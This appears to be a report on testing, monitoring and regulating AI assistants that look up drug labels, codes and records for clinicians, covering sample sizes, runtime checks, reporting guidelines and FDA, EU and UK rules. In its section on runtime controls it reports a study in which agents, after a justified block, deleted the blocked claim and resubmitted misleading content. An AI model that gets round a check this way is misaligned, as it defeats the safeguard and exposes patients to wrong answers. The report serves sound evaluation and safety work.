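Answers can vary between runs, as the NHS medication reviews did, so the tester should ask each question several times, starting a new conversation each time. Eminovic and colleagues ran two of their six models three times, and the repeated runs agreed in 87.5% to 89.3% of cases. An assistant that gets a question wrong one time in five will pass a single test 80% of the time but five in a row only 33% of the time (0.8 to the fifth power). The tester should therefore report how many questions the assistant answered correctly every time, as well as its average accuracy.

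Repeated runs do not increase the number of cases. If the assistant answers 100 questions three times each, the hospital still has evidence about only 100 questions. Eminovic and colleagues therefore analyzed all the runs of one base case as a single unit.

### How many cases are enough

Even a test with no errors leaves some doubt about the true error rate. If the rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

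(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains this "rule of three" to surgeons and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. With no errors in 300 cases, the upper bound is about 1%. A bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000 cases, and more if the assistant makes any errors:

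| Errors found | Cases needed for a 1% bound | Cases needed for a 0.1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 470 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 6,300 |

A good assistant can easily fail a test that allows no errors. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 cases without a mistake. A hospital that expects an occasional error should plan a larger test from the start. Adding cases after a failure until the result looks acceptable would invalidate the calculation.

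The bound also applies only to the kind of question tested. If 30 of the 300 cases involve look-alike names and the assistant gets them all right, its error rate on such names could still be nearly 10%.

Checking 3,000 answers by hand would take 250 hours at five minutes each, so a bound of 0.1% is most practical for errors that a program can score, such as wrong identifiers. For misquoted warnings, many hospitals will probably have to accept a looser bound and keep a pharmacist's review.

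The rule is not suited to comparing products. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes it as deliberately pessimistic and says it can lead to incoherent comparisons. For example, an assistant with no errors in 100 cases has a bound of 3%, and one with no errors in 300 has a bound of 1%. The second bound is lower only because that assistant was tested on more cases, which does not show that it is safer.

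### Controls while the assistant is in use

Software can stop some of the remaining errors before they reach the user. Each of these controls works on a different part of the lookup:

| Control | Errors it can catch | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reject identifiers absent from the current release, or from the release in force on the date of the visit | Nonexistent and expired codes | Real codes for the wrong disease, drug or trial |
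| Fetch the cited record again and compare it with the answer | Invented quotations and misreported values | The right quotation from the wrong record, and errors in the record itself |
| Show the source's version and date | Old labels and outdated copies, if the reader notices | The current label of the wrong drug |
| Log every call, with its parameters and reply | Skipped lookups and wrong filters, when someone reads the log | Any error that no one investigates |
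| Report "no record" and "query failed" separately | Outages that look like reassurance | Searches that run normally with a wrong name |

The study by Eminovic and colleagues gives the best estimate of the combined effect of such controls, although its agents wrote documents instead of answering questions. One layer consisted of 11 fixed rules, which checked, for example, whether a cited source existed and was current. In another, a language model compared each proposed entry with all the available sources.

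| Safeguards | Runs with a high-severity error |
|---|---|
| Permissions and standard system checks only | 19.4% |
| With fixed rules | 16.7% |
| With fixed rules and a checking model | 13.2% |

The two layers together removed about a third of these errors. The reduction from the rules alone could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from a fall of 6.1 points to a rise of 0.5). Such rules check where a statement came from, but many of the false statements came from a real, current document. On the misleading versions, agents opened the altered document in 83% of runs, and 58% of the erroneous statements cited it.

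With both layers, the checks blocked entries 595 times in 546 runs, and 68% of these blocks were unnecessary. The agents could revise a blocked entry, so they completed about as many tasks as before, but in a hospital some blocks would take up a person's time. Replacing the checking model with the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not reduce errors further in the two agents tested. In 24% of the runs with a justified block, a high-severity error remained, for example because the agent deleted the blocked claim and resubmitted the misleading content.

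A connector's designer must therefore decide what happens after a block. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) describes a strict procedure for questions about a clinical database. The checking model sends an instruction back to the first model, which runs a new query, and all the checks start again. The checking model may not supply a corrected number itself. After a second failure, or if the checking model is unavailable, the system declines to answer. This is a sensible default for doses and warnings, where no answer is safer than a wrong one. The message should still include the specific fault, a lesson from the MedGuard experiments.

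The software has to track the status of each source to distinguish missing records from failed searches. Wang and colleagues' DrugClaw labels each source as enabled, degraded (only partial data), missing (no local data, but the online service works) or disabled (unreachable). The agent leaves unreachable sources out of its plan, which avoids failed calls. However, a user who is not told that DailyMed was unreachable may assume that the assistant searched it, so the answer should include the source's status.

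Logs need enough detail to reconstruct a lookup later. Lopez and colleagues had stored scores labelled as retrieval-assisted, but could not verify from the saved files that the scores came from the original retrieval runs. A useful log entry includes the time, the versions of the model and connector, the parameters, the full reply, the source's release and the final answer. OpenAI advises organisations with specific audit requirements to confirm that its log fields meet them.

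A hospital that uses another company's connector can't install most of these controls, but it can ask the supplier which ones exist, test them by blocking a source or submitting an expired code, and run its own identifier checks on the logged answers.

### Retesting and monitoring

A test result applies to one combination of model, connector and database, and any of the three can change without notice. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* warns that the same chatbot name may refer to different models over time. Eminovic and colleagues could not select a dated version of GPT-6.1-Sol because OpenAI did not offer one.

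| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Model or its instructions | The full test, including the comparison without the connector |
| Connector | Searches with known results, filters, long lists, and empty and failed replies, then a sample of full answers |
| Database release | Questions about new, changed and deleted records, after updating the answer key |

The hospital can run a small fixed set of questions every week to catch unannounced changes. When an answer changes, the tester compares the current official record with the saved one. If the record is the same, the model or the connector has probably changed, or the answer varies from run to run.

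Someone should also check a random sample of live answers by starting from the original question and repeating the lookup. Staff complaints are a poor substitute because users seldom report an error that looks right. If a pharmacist checks 50 answers a week, the chance of finding at least one error that week is 39% when 1% of answers are wrong and 92% when 5% are. Such a sample would reveal a serious deterioration quickly, but collecting 300 cases would take six weeks.

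New uses need their own tests. If pharmacists start asking about children's doses, a validation based on adult label warnings doesn't cover those questions. Organisations can lose track of new uses. CHAI reports that one health system had about three times as many agents built with its approved tools as uses that had passed formal review.

### Reporting standards

Many published evaluations leave out details that a hospital would need to repeat them. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* reviewed 137 articles and found that 99.3% tested proprietary models without giving enough information to identify them. In 64.5%, the researchers used subjective judgements to define a correct answer. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) found that 210 records in a collection of about 760 evaluations named only an unspecified version of ChatGPT. These model names came from an earlier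 review, so some of the original papers may have been more precise.

Two guidelines address these gaps. In *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, the CHART Collaborative (2025) set out 12 reporting items after consulting 531 people. Researchers should report the model's version, the date and place of each query, the prompts, all the responses, the reference standard and the reason for the sample size. CHART does not cover randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time. For those, it recommends adding an established guideline for the study's design, such as CONSORT for randomised trials.

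TRIPOD-LLM, which has 19 main items, covers a wider range of studies, including those that develop a model or evaluate it in a hospital. Among other details, researchers should report the dates of the oldest and newest text used in development and testing, how well the assessors agreed, how the model compared with people, and any results after an update. The dates help readers judge whether the model could have memorised the answers.

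Both guidelines concern what researchers report, so a badly designed study can satisfy them. Neither has a specific item for the connector's version, the database release or the tool log, and a study of a connected assistant should report all three. CHAI's *Unified T&E Framework* is also incomplete for this purpose, since it lists 17 measures for tool calls but none for its category of interaction with data. According to CHAI's *Methodology for T&E Framework Development*, the literature review behind the framework excluded decision-support tools that take no autonomous action, so a hospital that wants only a reliable lookup will have to adapt the framework.

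## What regulators require

The law treats a connected assistant according to its use. An assistant that recommends doses may be a medical device, one that suggests billing codes can lead to a false claim, and one that produces evidence about a drug has to satisfy the FDA's drug reviewers. Much of the official text on AI is not binding, and some of it is still in draft. This was the position in December 2026:

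| Rule or document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance of January 29, 2026 | Which decision-support software is a medical device | Final, but not legally binding |
| FDA guidance of 2017 | Clinical evaluation of software devices | Withdrawn on January 7, 2026 |
| FDA discussion paper of August 2026 | Generative AI in medical devices | A request for comments |
| FDA guidance of January 2025 | AI used as evidence about drugs | Draft |
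| Part 11 of the FDA's regulations | Electronic records and signatures | Binding |
| EU AI Act, transparency duties | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | In force since August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | AI in medical devices | Adopted, but not applicable until August 2, 2028 |
| Annex 22 of the EU's manufacturing guide | AI in medicines factories | Draft |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Medical devices, including AI software | Binding |

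The FDA withdrew the guidance one day after revising its policy on decision support, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). But the text came from an international forum of device regulators, and the FDA's January 29 guidance still lists the forum's version among existing policies. It is unclear how much weight the agency now gives it.

### The FDA's test for decision-support software

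In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, so its makers do not need the FDA's permission to sell it. The software must meet four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains in detail:

1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace or continuous glucose readings.
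2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records, clinical guidelines or approved drug labels.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software with a medical purpose remains a device if it fails any one of these criteria. Pharmacists and nurses count as professionals, but patients and caregivers do not. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers is therefore a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules on some low-risk kinds.

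For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers state the software's purpose, its users and the information it needs. Makers should also describe in plain language how they developed and tested it, including the data and the results of any clinical studies. Each answer should come with the relevant facts about the patient and a note of anything missing or corrupted. A maker may use another approach if it still allows independent review. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for that review.

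A link to the official label does much to meet this criterion, because the label is the basis of the answer. The link shows much less about why the model chose that label. An assistant that reported a failed DailyMed search as "no warnings found" would arguably not meet the criterion, because it would hide that information was missing.

The criterion concerns what the maker intends the software to make possible. In the same guidance, the FDA warns about automation bias, but makers generally do not have to show that clinicians catch errors, and in experiments clinicians often missed them. The FDA says only that some developers may need to run usability tests. The guidance also sets no minimum accuracy, so an assistant can fall outside device law and still be unreliable.

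### A label, an interaction and a dose

Looking up a label is the easiest case. One of the FDA's examples of non-device software recommends how to use a drug for the disease in a patient's record, consistent with the current version of the approved label. An assistant that relied on an old stored copy would not fit this example. The pharmacist's question about albuterol warnings is simpler still, since it involves no patient details. The FDA adds that makers should keep the information up to date, display its source prominently and give users a way to get the latest version.

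An interaction warning for a clinician is normally not a device either. The FDA's examples include software that shows a professional the known interactions between the drugs they enter, and software that checks a patient's drugs and allergies against current labels or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources. The agency suggests that such alerts link directly to a trusted source, such as DailyMed.

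A reply of "no interaction found" is harder for a professional to review because there is no passage to link to. The same checker would be a device if its maker intended it for patients, or for emergencies with no time to read a label.

Calculating a dose for a particular patient is the hardest case, because the FDA gives no example of a dose calculator for clinicians, and its closest examples support different conclusions. Software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose is a device, because the patient uses it and the decision is urgent. Software that recommends an antidote for a probable overdose of digoxin, a heart drug, is also a device.

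But the FDA takes a softer line on software that recommends one specific antibiotic for a clinician to consider. A single recommendation would normally fail the third criterion. Under a policy called enforcement discretion, however, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Applied to doses, these examples suggest the following results:

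| Request | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist asks for the label's dose range in kidney disease | Not a device | Reference information from the current label |
| A doctor asks for the one suitable dose for a stable patient and can see the calculation | A device, but the FDA would probably not enforce its rules | Only one appropriate option, with time to check it |
| A doctor in intensive care asks for an insulin rate to start immediately | A device | Time-critical decision |
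| A patient asks how much insulin to take before lunch | A device | Not for a professional, and time-critical |

If several doses would be reasonable and the assistant offered only one, enforcement discretion would not apply. Enforcement discretion also protects a maker less than the statutory exclusion does, because the software is still legally a device and the FDA can later decide to enforce the requirements for devices.

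A user could type all four requests into the same chat window. The FDA assesses each function of a product separately, so one assistant could be unregulated for label lookups and regulated for insulin doses. A maker that wants to stay outside device law therefore has a stronger case if the assistant declines requests that its stated purpose excludes.

### The dispute over general assistants

Because so much depends on intended use, critics argue that companies can avoid review by describing their products carefully. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, makes this argument about ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. The product draws on health records that users upload and helps them understand test results, but OpenAI says in its marketing that the product is not a diagnostic tool. The centre argues that this disclaimer is not enough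 to escape regulation. FDA rules support the principle, since the agency can infer intended use from a product's design, advertising and distribution.

In practice, the FDA has not regulated these products. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI but none that use generative AI, and that commercial chatbots were outside its purview. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told the outlet that chatbots need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health.

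Developers reply that looking up a reference is low risk and that review would slow useful tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes a broader case for the industry in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Its members include device makers and suppliers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The Chamber warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to beneficial tools and discourage investment. It also asks the FDA not to call software a "device" if it falls outside the statutory definition.

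This complaint predates the current products. Critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support argued that it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The January 2026 revision moved toward the critics' position, and Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, presented it as a cut in unnecessary regulation. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the agency made these substantial changes without first asking for public comment, which is unusual.

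Developers have the better legal argument on label lookups by professionals, because the FDA's examples of non-device software include them. The claim that such lookups are low risk is a factual one. It is reasonable when the reader opens the official text, but much weaker when the result is "no interaction found". The critics' case is strongest for doses and for products aimed at patients, who fall outside the statutory exclusion. But a review before launch would not solve the whole problem, because it could not cover later updates.

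### What the FDA may do next

On August 18, 2026, the FDA requested public feedback on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it says is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) contrasts a score for the risk of future heart disease with a more directive output, an instruction to seek emergency care.

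Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not settle the main dispute, which is over which functions are devices. The FDA discusses agents that plan several steps or use external tools, a description that fits a connected assistant, but concludes only that some may be devices and others may not.

When software is a medical device, its manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished product, even if another company supplied the model. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and respond to updates of that model. Suppliers could voluntarily file information about their models with the agency, and device makers could cite it in their own applications. Another question is whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before launch in return for close monitoring afterwards. This approach would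 suit connected assistants because their data sources keep changing.

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. Formal guidance could take years. Covington notes that the agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the key guidance documents years later.

Until then, most of the responsibility for a harmful answer stays with the clinician and the hospital. An American malpractice case usually depends on whether the clinician took reasonable care, and acting on an unchecked answer may not meet that standard. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the companies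 are best equipped to evaluate them. Such a rule would not help a hospital whose assistant is not a medical device.

### AI as evidence about a drug

A drug company that uses AI output to support an application faces a different test, which the FDA set out in a draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The draft covers models whose output supports a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality (Citeline, *Artificial Intelligence*). It excludes drug discovery, so it doesn't apply to a chemist who searches ChEMBL for promising compounds.

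The company has to establish the model's credibility, meaning justified trust in its output for one stated context of use. The draft framework has seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including the model's exact role and any other evidence.
3. Assess the risk of using the model.
4. Plan how to establish its credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
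6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

The risk in the third step depends on how much the model influences the decision and on the consequences of a wrong decision. Suppose a company studying whether a drug causes liver injury uses an assistant to list the diagnosis codes that count as an injury. The model has little influence if two epidemiologists check every code against patients' charts, but a lot if the list goes straight into the analysis. The consequences are serious in both cases because a wrong list could hide a real danger, but the unchecked list would need much stronger evidence because the model has more influence.

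If that evidence is insufficient, the company can test the model more rigorously, add controls, bring in other evidence to reduce the model's influence, or decide not to use the model for this purpose. This framework suits a connected assistant better than the device test does because it requires evidence about the specific task.

*Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, from the FDA's drug centre, still described the document as a draft in mid-2026. On January 14, 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) released ten shared principles for using AI to generate evidence throughout a drug's life cycle. The FDA (2026) presents them as a foundation for good practice, and they create no legal duties.

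Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations has been binding since 1997. It applies to records that the FDA requires and a company keeps electronically, such as trial data. The company must validate its systems and limit who can use them. It must also keep a secure, time-stamped audit trail that records when anyone creates, changes or deletes an entry and keeps the earlier values readable. An electronic signature must show who signed, when, and for what purpose, such as approval.

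If a safety officer asks an assistant how to code a side effect and enters the answer in the trial database, the entry is a record under Part 11, though a chat about a drug label normally is not. The audit trail will show who entered the code and when. Part 11 does not specifically require the company to keep the assistant's tool call, so a company that wants to explain the code to an inspector years later needs its own log of the lookup.

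### Medicines manufacturing in Europe

European regulators are rewriting their guide to good manufacturing practice. GMP Publishing's *EU GMP Guide* describes the drafts, which include clearer requirements for electronic records and signatures, a revised Annex 11 on computer systems and a new Annex 22 on AI. The consultation closed on October 7, 2025.

The draft Annex 22 would keep language models out of critical applications, such as those that affect patient safety, because their output can vary. It may allow them in non-critical work, according to European Pharmaceutical Review. An assistant could perhaps help staff find a procedure but could not decide whether a batch of medicine is fit for release.

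That restriction may be dropped. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that many respondents to the consultation supported allowing language models, and that the EMA scheduled a workshop for June 30 and July 1, 2026, as part of its reassessment. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a consultancy's guide updated on October 19, still describes the annex as a consultation draft.

Manufacturers meanwhile have to follow the existing Annex 11, which applies to any computer system. American inspectors are also applying general rules to AI. In April 2026, an FDA warning letter to a manufacturer included a separate subsection on inappropriate use of AI, according to the software company Scilife.

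### The EU AI Act, device law and the UK

The EU postponed much of its AI Act shortly before the main duties were due to begin. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on July 27, 2026. It moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. The deadline for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, moved from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028, according to a table by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

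The delay does not cover the Act's transparency duties, which have applied since August 2, 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The EU's Medical Device Regulation also remains in force, and it has no exclusion for software that lets a professional review its reasoning. EU guidance treats simple search as outside device law, but software that informs treatment decisions for individual patients generally needs an independent assessment. A dose calculator for doctors that the FDA would not regulate could therefore need certification in Germany.

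The two European laws may overlap less in future. The European Commission can now limit the AI Act where a sector's own law already has similar requirements, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. In December 2025, it also proposed making the device rules the primary framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

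In the UK, AI with a medical purpose falls under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The regulator, the MHRA, calls intended purpose a core principle of these rules in its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*. The report covers a February 2026 workshop on how to define and validate that purpose for AI. British regulators therefore face the same difficulty with general assistants as the FDA. British law has no equivalent of the four American criteria.

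### Wrong claims and coverage decisions

In the United States, the Cures Act also excludes billing software from the definition of a medical device. The provider that submits a claim to Medicare is responsible for its accuracy, even if an assistant suggested the code. Under the False Claims Act, a provider that knowingly submits a false claim can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so the government does not have to prove an intent to defraud.

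An honest mistake does not meet this standard, but the provider must still return any overpayment. Suppose an assistant codes one patient's plantar fasciitis as Ledderhose disease and nobody notices. The clinic must correct the claim once it finds the error. If the clinic's audits had shown the same mistake for months and it had kept submitting the claims, the government could argue that it was reckless. The assistant's supplier could also be liable, because the Act covers anyone who knowingly causes a false claim.

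Medicare has separate rules for using AI to decide coverage in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. CMS told these insurers in February 2024 that they may use AI to help make a decision but remain responsible for following Medicare's rules. Each decision must reflect the individual patient's history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. An insurer cannot end payment for a nursing home stay solely because software predicts that most similar patients would have left by then. A physician or another suitable professional must review any denial based on medical necessity.

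CMS adopted a similar safeguard for WISeR, a pilot it announced in 2025 to test AI in prior authorization for certain services under traditional Medicare. Software may help assess a request, but only a licensed clinician may refuse it. A clinic that uses a connector to look up a coverage policy has no comparable duty to involve a clinician, but it is still responsible for any claim it submits after misreading the policy.
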